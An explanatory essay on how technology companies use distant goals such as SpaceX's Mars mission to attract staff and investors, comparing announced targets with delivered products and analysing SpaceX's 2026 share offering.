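# Announced ambitions and delivered results in high-profile technology companies

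## How a distant goal attracts people and money

SpaceX is an American rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002 with the long-term aim of settling Mars. No one has yet travelled to Mars, and the company earns its money from other businesses. In 2025, 61% of its sales came from Starlink, its satellite internet service, according to Outlook Business. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's AI revenue exceeded Starlink's in the third quarter of 2026.

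Companies in other fields also announce a distant goal, one that is many years away or depends on technology that does not yet exist, such as a humanoid robot that can do any job. They use the goal to hire staff and raise money. Along the way they build intermediate products, which are useful enough to sell in their own right, such as a reusable rocket. Admirers of these companies tend to list the products and critics the missed dates. Both lists are often accurate, so comparing them requires agreed terms.

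### Kinds of announcement and kinds of outcome

A mission states an aim without a date. For example, *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an anonymous online digest of SpaceX's 2026 share prospectus, quotes the company's mission as "to build the systems and technologies necessary to make life multiplanetary". This mission has no deadline for SpaceX to miss. A dated target is a public statement that a specific result will exist by a specific time, so the company fails if that time passes without the result. In a demonstration, a company shows something that works, or appears to work, on a stage, on film or on a test range. The demonstration concerns the present, and the audience draws its own conclusions about the future.

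Companies often combine a demonstration, a sales forecast and a long-term mission. For example, an executive might have a robot walk across a stage, say that sales will begin next year, and add that such machines will one day do all manual work. Because the walk was real, the sales date seems more reliable than it is, and the sales date makes the mission seem close. Each claim needs to be tested separately. Observers can assess the walk by finding out whether anyone was steering the robot from backstage and how often it falls over. They can check the sales date after a year, but they may have no way to test the mission.

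It can also be harder to hold people to promises about the distant future. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, doubt the common view that people who make promises about technology will always have to answer for them. They point out that some predictions lie so far ahead and depend on so many unknowns that nobody could hold a group responsible when they fail to come true. People who make nearer predictions can face scrutiny and possibly punishment. A company with a distant goal therefore runs this risk mainly when it sets targets with dates.

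A dated target can end in one of five ways:

- Delivered on time: the named result exists by the named date.
- Delivered late: the same result arrives after the date. A target whose date has passed while work continues is late too, by an amount nobody knows yet.
- Replaced: the company puts another goal in its place and works on that.
- Abandoned: the company stops, with or without an announcement, and puts nothing in its place.
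- Not checkable: the wording allows no test that both a supporter and a critic would accept, or the evidence stays inside the company.

Real promises are hard to sort into these categories because people reword them over time. Pollock and Williams describe an example that one of them witnessed. An analyst from Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, was reviewing his old slides in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had forecast that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years after the forecast, he asked for a show of hands, and most of the audience thought it had still not happened. He then asked how many campuses had a large share of courses that mixed online and classroom teaching. A few more hands went up, and he told the audience that part of the forecast was coming true. He had also expected Western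 Governors University, an online institution, to have a dramatic effect on higher education. When the audience laughed at this, he replied that it had at least shaken things up. He had replaced the first forecast with an easier target and the second with a claim that nobody could check. To score a promise fairly, an evaluator has to use the wording from the day it was announced.

For targets that arrive late, two numbers help. Suppose a company announces at time *a* that a result will exist by time *t*, and delivers it at time *d*. Then:

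slip = *d* − *t*

relative slip = (*d* − *t*) / (*t* − *a*)

Slip is the delay itself, and relative slip is the delay divided by the time the company originally allowed. Take two invented companies that both make a promise in 2020. One says it will sell a household robot by 2022 and the other says it will land a craft on Mars by 2030, and both deliver four years late. Their slip is the same. But the robot company has a relative slip of 2 and the Mars company one of 0.4, which is to say that the robot took three times as long as promised and the landing 1.4 times as long. (The total time is always one plus the relative slip, multiplied by the time allowed.)

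If the product has not arrived, the latest date the company has announced serves as *d*. This gives a minimum, since the date may move again. If nobody has offered a new date, the time already elapsed also gives a minimum. When the Gartner analyst polled his audience, his forecast had a slip of at least five years and a relative slip of at least 1. Both measures run from the first date announced, because otherwise a company that moved its target back by a year every year would never be more than a year late. Relative slip can make delays to short promises look too serious, so it makes sense to look at both measures. For example, a product promised in three months that takes nine has as bad a relative slip as the household robot, though few customers would remember the wait.

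### The promise-requirement cycle

The standard account of how a promise gathers support comes from *Promising technology*, the doctoral thesis of the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente (1993). He studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (advanced filters for liquids and gases) and the international race to build high-definition television. He came to think that new technologies begin more often with a promise than with a problem that engineers identify and then solve. His central claim is that promises turn into requirements, so that people who were once free to make or ignore a promise later find that they have to act on it. Other researchers now call this the promise-requirement cycle.

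The process starts with a broad promise that attracts allies and money. Pollock and Williams quote van Lente's maxim: "by sketching a future, others will find reasons to participate". Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, argues that to be persuasive, a promise must be tied to a problem people already recognise, the more urgent the better, and the person making it must be credible through past work or associates. Rivalry also plays a large part. At membrane conferences, van Lente heard engineers asking what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding. Each organisation treated the others' interest as evidence that the field was real, and its own entry then became evidence for the next. One interviewee told him that membrane technology must be worth attention because someone from a university was writing its history.

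Many promises fail because they attract no supporters. Joly thinks specialists' support comes first, since a promise that experts reject will not last long with anyone else. Ambitious promises attract support, but they also carry risk. He suggests that the broader the claims for a technology, the stronger the case its opponents will build against it, and that both sides can end up arguing over remote prospects instead of discussing the actual research.

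If enough people join, the work gains a protected space: a budget, a team and a period in which nobody demands a quick return. Van Lente found that expectations protected the project inside AKZO in this way and also shaped what it studied. A new technology needs this protection because it usually performs worse than the one it is meant to replace. The protection can end too early, since backers with loose ties to a project can leave for a more fashionable one before there are any results. It can also last too long, a problem that gets less attention. A team that avoids hard questions about revenue can also avoid them about physics, and continue for years with an approach that a stricter sponsor would have stopped.

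The promise then becomes specific. "People living on Mars" is too vague for an engineer to work from, but it implies a vehicle that can lift a certain mass, survive a landing, fly again and cost less than a certain amount per launch. Engineers can design to these requirements, and backers can check progress against them. This stage tends to produce intermediate products, because a rocket that meets the requirements can also carry other people's satellites.

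Moore's law is a standard example of a promise that became a requirement. In the 1960s Gordon Moore predicted that the complexity of microchips would keep growing geometrically. Van Lente argues that the law held for so long because chip makers believed it, assumed their competitors did too, and paid for the research needed to keep up. Pollock and Williams accept the example but dispute the conclusion people often draw from it, that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it. On that view, it would not matter whether the prediction was informed or arbitrary. The view also leaves out newcomers and outside events, which can upset even a belief shared by a whole industry.

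Translating a distant goal into milestones can go wrong. A team may meet every milestone and then find that they did not describe the goal. A milestone that made sense when it was written into a contract may also bind the engineers long after they learn that it no longer does.

Finally, the results shape the next promise. Backers tolerate some gap between promises and results. A success should earn the company enough trust to make a larger promise, and a shortfall should lead it to revise, qualify or drop the promise. This works only if people draw the right lesson from a failure. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, whose examples include Mars missions and the Hyperloop (a proposed system of passenger pods in tubes), observes that promise makers usually blame a shortage of resources: too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready. Each of these explanations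 is sometimes true, but each can also be used to justify giving the same people more money or fewer rules.

A promise can survive a disappointment that everyone notices. *The role of overpromising in system change*, a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, compares two waves of enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy, in the 1970s and around 2000. Both times, the vision suited the mood of the period and relied on hopes for another technology that would make it possible. Failure in one field can also raise doubts about others. Joly describes how the poor results of gene therapy led public authorities to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole, including branches that had little to do with gene therapy.

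Van Lente studied research projects and whole industries, so his account needs some adjustment for a company with a famous founder. The main difference is probably that the company can sell an intermediate product while it pursues the distant goal. A laboratory that depends on grants has to satisfy its sponsors in every cycle, but a company with a profitable product can miss a target that would have closed the laboratory, pay for the next attempt itself, and promise again.

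### Expectations as a business

The cycle also includes intermediaries, who make their living between those who make promises and those who decide whether to believe them. In a 2010 paper, Pollock and Williams coined the term "promissory organisation" for any intermediary that routinely produces claims about the future of technology. They argued that such organisations help to shape the markets they describe. Their example was Gartner, the largest of the firms known as industry analysts.

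In one of Pollock and Williams's cases, an English local council they call Melchester was buying software to manage its dealings with residents. The staff liked a young supplier but were nervous that none of them had heard of it, so they asked Gartner. No analyst there, in Britain or the United States, had heard of it either, and Gartner advised that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The supplier objected that Gartner had no category for what it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the supplier, was impressed, and told the council that it should perhaps not read too much into Gartner's unfamiliarity with the firm, but the council dropped the supplier soon afterwards. Pollock and Williams conclude that whoever defines the categories strongly influences which firms get to compete. One purchase cannot show how much Gartner's advice mattered beyond the doubts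 the staff already had, but the order of events fits their reading.

Gartner's best-known product at the time was the Magic Quadrant, a chart that sorts suppliers into four boxes by their "ability to execute" and their "completeness of vision". A supplier is therefore scored on its account of the future as well as its present performance. Suppliers fought over their positions and accused Gartner of bias. Gartner defended the chart at length, and one of its analysts told the researchers that anything he published took 42 days and at least two peer reviews. At the conference, by contrast, another analyst cheerfully went through his failed forecasts, and nobody seemed to think less of him. Pollock and Williams inferred that getting some promises wrong matters more than getting others wrong. The firm guarded the categories and rankings that customers acted on, and dropped its grander predictions.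 The researchers' evidence comes from one firm, which they studied wherever they could get access, so the pattern is plausible but still needs testing elsewhere.

Sixteen years later, Pollock and Williams (2026), *After Hype*, extended the argument to the whole digital economy. They call the dotcom boom of the late 1990s "hype in the wild", a time when founders, journalists and investors inflated one another's expectations and no one answered for the results. They argue that since the crash, analysts and other raters have tamed hype into something companies can plan around. One of their examples is Juvo, a start-up that wanted to give people without good access to banks a digital financial identity. Its first pitch made no impression on the analysts. Juvo then recast itself as "financial identity as a service", a label that suited the way analysts sort the market, and won their endorsement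 and a partnership with Mastercard. A profession has grown up to coach start-ups for meetings with analysts. Its members warn against phrases such as "game changer", which experienced listeners take as a bad sign.

Scholars disagree about whether analysts' ratings make promises more honest. Joly criticizes Gartner's hype cycle, a curve on which excitement about a technology rises to a peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then slowly recovers. He argues that if disappointment is a natural stage for every technology, nobody has to account for the promises that caused it, and nobody learns much from the ones that failed. Pollock and Williams think accountability has grown, because rankings and repeated briefings force companies to produce evidence sooner. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Joly has in mind sweeping promises about biotechnology or nanotechnology,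 while Pollock and Williams mostly watched companies selling software that a customer could try out within months. Analysts do not publish annual rankings for goals as distant as a Mars settlement, so such goals probably escape most of the discipline that *After Hype* describes, but their intermediate products do not.

Pollock and Williams also warn that, in their own field, accounts of innovation centred on a charismatic founder tend to credit the founder's storytelling for the success and overlook the institutions and infrastructure that made the story workable. Such accounts also over-represent successful innovations, because people write fewer histories of failures. Moore's law, for example, is famous because it held. There were presumably many predictions that engineers believed just as firmly and that came to nothing, and until someone compiles them, it is hard to tell how much belief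 contributed to the success of Moore's law.

### Coordination, or risk passed to others

People can accept that this pattern exists and still disagree about whether it is good. One argument in its favour is that bold promises help people act together. A large new technology needs suppliers, trained staff, regulators, customers and lenders, and none of them has much reason to act before the others do. A promise that they all believe gets them to act at the same time. It is also unreasonable to ask for proof beforehand, because much of it only exists later, after early versions have improved with use and costs have fallen with volume. Even Joly, who is mostly a critic, repeats the French sociologist Bruno Latour's remark that a technology becomes efficient because people use it. Pollock and Williams add the economist Albert Hirschman's older idea of the "hiding hand", in which people underestimate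 how hard a project will be, commit themselves, and then find solutions they would never have looked for had they known the difficulties. If Hirschman was right, an unrealistic date may be part of the reason some projects get built.

A problem with the hiding hand argument is that it assumes people will find solutions, and so leaves out those who committed themselves and found none.

On the other reading, people inside a company can see how far the work has got, but a recruit who accepts shares in place of salary, a small investor or a customer who pays in advance usually cannot. These outsiders bear much of the loss if the date slips. Joly adds that promoters describe a technology as radically new when they talk to investors and as nothing out of the ordinary when they talk to people worried about safety. In one of his examples, from France, supporters of genetically modified crops accused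 protesters of keeping treatment from children with cystic fibrosis, because one experimental maize produced an enzyme used in that treatment. It later emerged that there were other ways to get the enzyme. Such promises also harm some people who never believed them. Joly argues that once agricultural researchers had committed to modified crops, farming methods based on ecology lost the early support they would have needed to compete.

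Many backers, however, understand the risk they are taking. Pollock and Williams found that people in the technology business talk openly about hype, distinguish good hype from bad, and adjust for it. An investor who puts a little money into each of thirty long shots, expecting most of them to fail, has not been fooled when one does. How to judge a missed deadline therefore depends largely on what each backer knew, could have found out, and lost. A supplier's engineer who can inspect a rocket is better able to assess a promise about it than a saver who has only seen it on film.

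## Recruiting staff with a mission

Employees also rely on a company's promises, and they often risk more on one company than an investor does, since an engineer usually works for one employer at a time. A distant goal can attract applicants who already care about it, and some will accept lower pay or longer hours than they would elsewhere. If the company pays partly in shares, people who believe in the goal will probably value those shares more highly. The goal can also make an ordinary job feel important. An engineer who improves Starlink's antennas is helping to sell broadband, but can feel part of an effort "to extend the light of consciousness to the stars", a phrase Fortune (2026) quotes from SpaceX's mission statement.

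### Compensating wage differences

Economists use the term "compensating wage difference" for the extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant feature of a job, or the pay that workers give up for a pleasant one. As an invented example, suppose an aircraft maker offers an engineer $160,000 a year, and she is also considering a rocket company that wants to reach Mars. She would give up $20,000 a year to work towards Mars. The rocket company expects 15 more hours a week, or 720 hours over 48 weeks, and she values her free time at $50 an hour, so the longer hours cost her $36,000. Each year she would also receive shares that she thinks have a one in five chance of being worth $150,000 and will otherwise be worth nothing. If she doesn't mind the risk, she counts them as $30,000. The lowest salary she will accept is then:

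$160,000 − $20,000 + $36,000 − $30,000 = $146,000

Another engineer has the same alternatives and the same opinion of the shares, but no interest in Mars, so he would want $166,000. If the rocket company offers each of them $150,000, only the first accepts, so the salary selects for enthusiasm without anyone asking about it. A small company with thirty jobs to fill can limit itself to the most enthusiastic people, but one with thousands to fill also needs people who care less, and it will probably have to pay more to get them.

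The first engineer's minimum salary also depends on what she believes about the company. Suppose it misses several targets, and she now gives the shares a one in ten chance of paying off and would give up only $10,000 for the mission. Her minimum rises to $171,000, which gives her a reason to leave even though her salary and hours haven't changed.

### What experiments show about pay

Wage differences of this kind are hard to measure because able people tend to get both higher pay and more interesting work. Stern (2004) addressed this by comparing the job offers each postdoctoral biologist received, and found that jobs with more opportunity to do science paid less. The pattern held for jobs outside universities, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, cites Stern's work as evidence that employers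 who cater to scientists' interest in science can pay them less.

Burbano ran two experiments on online job sites. In the first, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small payments, and offered a one-minute job interpreting images. Some workers read about the company's charitable giving before they named the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents. The company then drew a payment at random and gave the job only to workers who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Among 434 workers, those who had read the message asked for an average of 14.0 cents and the others for 15.8 cents, but the difference was only marginally significant. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers did, and the message lowered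 their request by about 6 cents.

For the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44% less than the others' average of $131. There were only 79 bids, and a few very high ones strongly affected the averages. When Burbano left out the top and bottom 2% and adjusted for differences between the applicants, the gap fell to $33. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, so she could not be sure which part had lowered the bids.

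A survey after the first experiment suggested that workers took the charity programme as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. Those who agreed that it showed the employer was trustworthy had asked for about 3 cents less than those who did not. This makes the result harder to apply to a rocket company, because a plan to reach Mars within a few years may lead workers to expect weekend work rather than considerate treatment.

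Insiya Hussain, a management professor, and her colleagues have another explanation for the lower pay. Marketplace's *When asking for higher pay from altruistic companies seems crass* (2023) reports her finding that messages about benefiting humanity make prospective employees 30% less likely to negotiate their starting salary. According to Lab Manager, the candidates felt uncomfortable asking for more and worried that hiring managers would think badly of them. If so, some applicants accept less because they are embarrassed to ask, and a company could lose the saving once they can cite a rival offer. Embarrassment might also help explain Burbano's second experiment, in which the start-up asked applicants to support its efforts and then saw their bids. It fits her first experiment less well, since those workers were filling in a form for a job worth a few cents.

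Students about to start their careers also say they would accept lower pay to work for a company with a social or environmental mission. Thomas Dohmen's team asked about 1,500 master's students in the Netherlands to rate fictitious job offers, according to ECONtribute, a German research cluster. The most altruistic students were the most attracted to such companies, though none of the students were giving up real money.

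The effects probably run in the same direction for rocket and AI engineers, but the percentages may differ. A gig worker who accepts low pay loses cents or dollars, while an engineer's choice affects years of income. Charity is also a different aim from settling Mars, which some applicants will see as a benefit to humanity and others as an interesting technical problem. Stern's biologists are a closer match because they were highly trained and choosing between real jobs. But they gave up money for something they would enjoy every day, even if the research led nowhere. Rocket engineers may feel the same way about building engines, in which case a company could pay them less whether or not they expected anyone to reach Mars. Cassar and Meier's review of research on meaning at work also cites evidence that not everyone cares about having a meaningful job.

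### Effort and long hours

The evidence on effort is more mixed. During the 2012 US presidential election, Carpenter and Gong randomly assigned people to work for either the Obama or the Romney campaign. IZA, a labour economics institute, reports that those who worked for their preferred candidate produced 27% more than people without strong feelings about the election, while those who worked for the opponent produced 43% less. Performance pay raised output by 86% among people working for the candidate they opposed, but by only 13% among those working for the one they preferred. A company whose staff share its aim may therefore have little need for bonuses. The drop among opponents was also larger than the gain among supporters, which gives a company reason to worry about changing its aim after hiring people who liked the old one.

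*Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports three laboratory experiments. In the first, workers' effort could generate a donation to charity, and they worked harder when it did, even if someone else had picked the charity. Employers who did not care about the mission took advantage of workers who did.

Fehrler and Kosfeld got a different result when they let workers generate donations to organisations of their choice. According to the trade magazine Human Resources Director, they concluded that a mission does not make workers in general more productive, but that some workers seek out jobs with a mission, and that employers can find them by offering lower salaries. The magazine also cites earlier evidence that people in non-profit organisations are more likely to work unpaid overtime than people in ordinary companies. If Fehrler and Kosfeld are right, many of those people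 would have been willing to work long hours anyway, and the mission mainly affected where they worked.

A mission can lead employers to offer higher wages, as it did in an experiment by Armouti-Hansen, Cassar and colleagues. When the work had no mission, employers badly underestimated how much extra effort workers would give in return for generous pay, so they offered less than would have been most profitable.

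### Whether applicants believe the goal

Any company can claim a grand aim in a job advertisement, so applicants have to decide which claims to take seriously. In *The Authenticity of Purpose Claims*, Valdés, Young-Hyman and colleagues measured how strongly job advertisements stressed a purpose and how many applications they drew. At companies with more than 1,000 employees, advertisements with a strong purpose drew about 50% more applications than those with a weak one. At companies with fewer than 50 employees, the difference was only about 10%.

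Large companies differ from small ones in many ways, so the researchers also ran experiments with invented companies. When they described a company with a strong purpose as larger, people thought it more capable of achieving its aim, found the claim more authentic and were more likely to say they would apply. Changing the company's affiliations while keeping its size the same had a similar effect. Valdés told the University of Pittsburgh that other studies had emphasised whether a company's motives were good. His team showed that a company's ability to deliver matters too.

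Intermediate products may therefore help with hiring as well as revenue. A reusable rocket is evidence that a company can build difficult things, so applicants may overlook delays in reaching Mars. A start-up with nothing to show yet might gain credibility from a well-known founder or partner. By the same reasoning, repeated delays should hurt recruitment most when they make applicants doubt the company's ability, and less when the company keeps delivering other things. But Valdés and colleagues did not test the effect of missed deadlines.

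### Shares as a recruiting tool

Shares let a company offer recruits more than it can afford in cash, provided that the recruits expect the shares to rise. Many companies use stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its sale of shares to the public, shows how much pay in shares and options can be worth. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, held options to buy shares at prices from $4.40 to $42.40. The lowest price was on an option that expires in 2030, and the highest was on one from October 2025. At the $135 a share that SpaceX expected to charge, he would gain $130.60 a share on the older option and $92.60 on the newer one. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, took 19,650 share units in place of about $727,000 of her 2025 salary.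 At $135 each, they would be worth about $2.65 million.

The gains also reached people well below the top. *How the historic SpaceX IPO is turning everyday workers into overnight millionaires* (Revell, 2026) reports that thousands of current and former employees, from rocket designers to baristas, had received stock. Tom Mueller, SpaceX's first employee, called the offering life-changing for staff (Moriarty, 2026, *SpaceX's first employee says historic $1.7T IPO will be 'life-changing'*).

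None of these people had to wait for anyone to reach Mars. Investors were buying launch, satellite and AI businesses, plus whatever value they placed on the distant goal. Johnsen can exercise some of his options only if SpaceX cuts the cost of putting a ton into orbit by 50%, 80% and 90% from its April 2022 level, or makes similar cuts in the cost of delivering Starlink. These intermediate targets resemble the specific requirements in van Lente's cycle, and they are built into an executive's pay.

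Staff can also gain from shares without believing in the goal. Under its share purchase plan, SpaceX can let employees buy shares at up to 15% below the market price at the start or end of a purchase period, whichever is lower. If the price rose from $100 to $140 over a six-month period, an employee could pay $85 for a share worth $140. The plan limits each employee to $25,000 of shares a year, based on the price at the start of the period.

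Recruits may overestimate what shares are worth. *Information Frictions and Employee Sorting between Startups* describes an experiment on a job board for start-ups, in which researchers showed some applicants expert ratings of the companies' science or business models. Applicants who saw the ratings moved towards the better-rated companies. But when the researchers had them bet on the outcomes, they were still far too optimistic about start-ups' chances. If the true chance of success in the earlier example were one in twenty, the engineer's yearly shares would be worth $7,500, not $30,000. She would then have given up part of her pay because she overestimated the shares' value. SpaceX's millionaires are a poor guide to those chances, because they worked for one of the most successful start-ups in history.

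### Why engineers join and leave

In its prospectus, SpaceX lists market pay, chances of promotion and visas for foreign candidates among the things that recruitment depends on. The passage does not mention the company's mission, but the list gives only examples, and companies write such passages to warn investors about risks. Still, a company that could rely on its mission to keep engineers' salaries low would have less reason to worry about matching the market.

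SpaceX also warns that it has lost new employees to competitors before it could benefit from training them, and that continued turnover could cause difficulties as it expands its AI business. That turnover is hard to connect to Mars, because much of the AI business came from xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, and many of its engineers had therefore joined a company with a different aim. AI engineers are also in short supply, which gives them plenty of reasons to move.

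Staff have good reasons to leave when a company drops its goal or keeps missing its dates. Those who accepted lower pay because they cared about the goal lose part of what they accepted it for, and their shares may also look less valuable. But the evidence that more of them do leave is weak. Well-known resignations, such as those of the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024, can't show whether staff in general leave more often after a goal changes. Comparing departures before and after the change with those at similar companies over the same period would be more informative.

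Shares make departures harder to interpret, because they can keep employees who have lost faith in the goal. Many of the options SpaceX gave its executives vest monthly over several years, and only if the holder still works there. One of Shotwell's grants from October 2025 runs until September 2031. Before the public offering, employees also had few chances to sell their shares. Evona, a recruiter for the space industry, describes limited buybacks, most recently in late 2025 at $421 a share, or about $84 adjusted for a later five-for-one split.

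The public offering gave many employees a new opportunity to leave. Dunham (2026), in *SpaceX IPO could make thousands of employees rich*, argued that SpaceX's real challenge as an employer would come when staff could cash out. The recruiter Evona expected some engineers to start looking elsewhere, though it also called SpaceX's mission "unusually compelling". Both were predictions, and Evona has an interest in engineers changing jobs. Even many departures would not show that employees had stopped believing in Mars, since some would leave simply because they could afford to. It would be stronger evidence of commitment to the mission if most of the newly rich employees stayed for years, especially those with no more shares to wait for.

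## Raising money on a distant goal: the SpaceX share offering

Investors, unlike engineers, can spread their risk over dozens of companies, which makes it easier for them to fund a goal that will probably never be achieved.

### Why back a goal that will probably fail

Take an invented project that costs $1 billion today. It has a 2% chance of a prize worth $30 billion, and it will yield intermediate products worth $0.6 billion whether or not the prize arrives. (All these amounts are in today's money.) The expected value, meaning the average result over many such projects, is:

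0.02 × $30 billion + $0.6 billion = $1.2 billion

That is $0.2 billion more than the cost, so an investor who can bear the risk has a reason to pay, even though there is a 98% chance that the prize won't appear. Neither the prize nor the products would justify the cost alone. If the prize doesn't appear, the investor still has the products but loses $0.4 billion.

Now suppose the prize comes ten years later than planned. Investors value later money less because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. If that return is 10% a year, they divide the prize by 1.1 for every year of delay, or by about 2.59 for ten years. The prize's contribution falls from $0.6 billion to about $0.23 billion, so the whole project is worth $0.83 billion and no longer pays. The project stops paying once the prize is a little over four years late. Dates therefore matter even to investors who doubt that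 the company will ever reach the goal.

They matter less if the products are valuable enough. If the products were worth $1 billion, the project would cover its cost no matter how late the prize came.

The weak point in the calculation is the 2%, because there are no past Mars settlements from which to estimate it. If the true chance is 1%, the project is worth $0.9 billion and the investor should refuse. A promoter who persuades an investor that the chance is 2% rather than 1% has changed the decision, and a later failure won't show which figure was right, because failure was likely either way. Even an investor who backed thirty such projects, each with an independent 2% chance of success, would have a 55% chance of winning no prize.

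Musk said on the day SpaceX's shares began trading that, early on, he "gave SpaceX a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at all", according to The Nightly's *Shares in Elon Musk’s SpaceX gain almost 20 per cent* (2026). The returns to early backers show why someone might accept such odds. SpaceX sold its first series of preferred shares at $1 each, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus it filed before setting a price. Each of those shares converts into fifty of today's, so the original buyers paid two cents a share for stock that SpaceX sold to the public at $135, or 6,750 times as much. Buyers of the most recent series paid $5.40 and made 25 times their money. Like the gains on the employees' shares, these returns came from a company that succeeded when few do.

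### Where the money comes from and where it goes

SpaceX's mission statement now covers more than other planets. Besides making life multiplanetary and carrying consciousness to the stars, the company wants "to understand the true nature of the universe". That aim matches the one Musk set for xAI, which brought the social network X with it into SpaceX. The accounts for 2025 treat all three companies as if they had been together throughout the year:

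| Business (2025, $ billion, rounded) | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Space (launches and Starship) | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| AI (including X) | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| Total | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

Most of the revenue came from people and businesses paying for internet access. Starlink doubled its subscribers during the year, from 4.4 million to 8.9 million. The connectivity business more than doubled its operating profit and was the only one of the company's three businesses to make one. Average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $91 in 2024 to $81 in 2025 and $66 in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that some of the growth came from cheaper plans and poorer markets.

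The space business lost money because it was developing Starship, a large reusable rocket intended for heavy satellites and eventually for Mars. Starship research cost $3.0 billion in 2025. Without it, the business would have made about $2.3 billion. Ordinary launches of the Falcon rockets, an intermediate product, therefore in effect paid for more than three-quarters of the research on their successor.

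AI took 61% of the capital spending, about four times the AI business's revenue and roughly three times Starlink's operating profit. SpaceX's operations brought in $6.8 billion in cash, while its capital spending used $20.7 billion. Lenders and investors supplied the difference. The gap widened in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings, $7.7 billion of it for AI, and its operations generated $1.0 billion. Its cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion over the quarter, even with $7.1 billion of new financing.

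Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, argues that SpaceX needed the public's money because it is a Mars company and everything else it does is infrastructure for the trip. A colony would need robots to build it, AI to run the robots and far more capital than a profitable rocket business could supply. On this reading, the merger with xAI makes sense as a step towards Mars.

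The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that AI data centres are expensive and xAI could not pay for its own. SpaceX told investors it would use the proceeds to expand AI computing, improve its rockets and launch sites, and enlarge its satellite networks, with anything left over going to general purposes. It did not mention Mars among these uses. It estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion a year, of which AI makes up $26.5 trillion and space $370 billion, or about 1.3%. The estimate has no separate line for travel to Mars.

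It is hard to choose between these readings from spending on Starship, because SpaceX would want a bigger rocket for its satellites even without the goal of reaching Mars. Spending that only the distant goal requires is a better indicator. Refuelling a spacecraft in orbit is one candidate, because SpaceX needs it to reach the Moon and the planets but not to put broadband satellites into low orbit.

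In the third quarter, after the prospectus came out, SpaceX's AI revenue overtook Starlink's. Much of the rise probably came from a May 2026 agreement to rent computing capacity to the AI company Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At the full rate, the contract brings in $3.75 billion a quarter, more than the whole connectivity business earned in the first quarter of the year. After the first three months, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so it may not last.

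### The vision and the warnings

SpaceX describes a future with a base on the Moon and cities on other planets, and lists asteroid mining and energy production on Mars among its future markets. A few pages later, it tells investors that many of these plans depend on "technologies that do not exist" and that the timeline for some may be "difficult or impossible to determine". It gives no assurance that it will meet its goals for Starship on schedule or at all, and says that shareholders may never earn a return.

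Lawyers write warnings like these for nearly every share offering, partly because they help protect the company if its forecasts fail, so readers learn little about SpaceX from their presence. The warnings specific to SpaceX are more useful. The company acknowledges that Starship has been delayed. It reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, classed several test flights as mishaps, including the twelfth in May 2026, and that each such finding can delay the next flight. It also says that its Falcon rockets cannot carry the next generation of Starlink satellites.

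That last warning changes the calculation for the invented project, which assumed that only the prize would be late. If the company's next products need the same rocket as the distant goal, a delay to the rocket postpones both. When the whole $1.2 billion is late, the project no longer pays off after a delay of less than two years, compared with more than four when only the prize is late. SpaceX's existing Starlink service and Falcon launches would continue, but the growth that investors paid for is more exposed, because SpaceX expects one Starship flight to add up to twenty times as much broadband capacity as a Falcon flight does now.

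The rocket would have to carry even more for the orbital data centres. SpaceX aims to launch 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year, which it says would mean carrying about one million metric tons to orbit annually. That is about 450 times the 2,213 tons it carried in 2025, which was already more than 80% of the world's total.

In its prospectus, SpaceX gave dates for its nearer plans. It expected Starship to begin delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, starting with the new broadband satellites. New satellites for mobile phones would follow in 2027, and the first orbital AI satellites "as early as 2028". It gave no date for people living on Mars, though Musk has offered several elsewhere. Shareholders can therefore check the company's progress on its intermediate products, but not on its more dramatic goal of settling Mars.

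### Price, proceeds and the shares since

On 11 June 2026, SpaceX priced its offering of 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The sale raised $75 billion, more than double the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The banks that handled the sale then used an option to buy 83.3 million more shares, which brought the total to about $85.7 billion before costs, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). By comparison, investors had paid about $6.5 billion for the preferred shares still outstanding from all its earlier rounds.

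Fortune (2026) calculated that the offering price valued SpaceX at roughly $1.77 trillion, or about 95 times its 2025 revenue. Buyers were paying for growth that had not happened yet. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the shares rose 19% on the first day of trading to close at $160.95, taking the company's value past $2 trillion.

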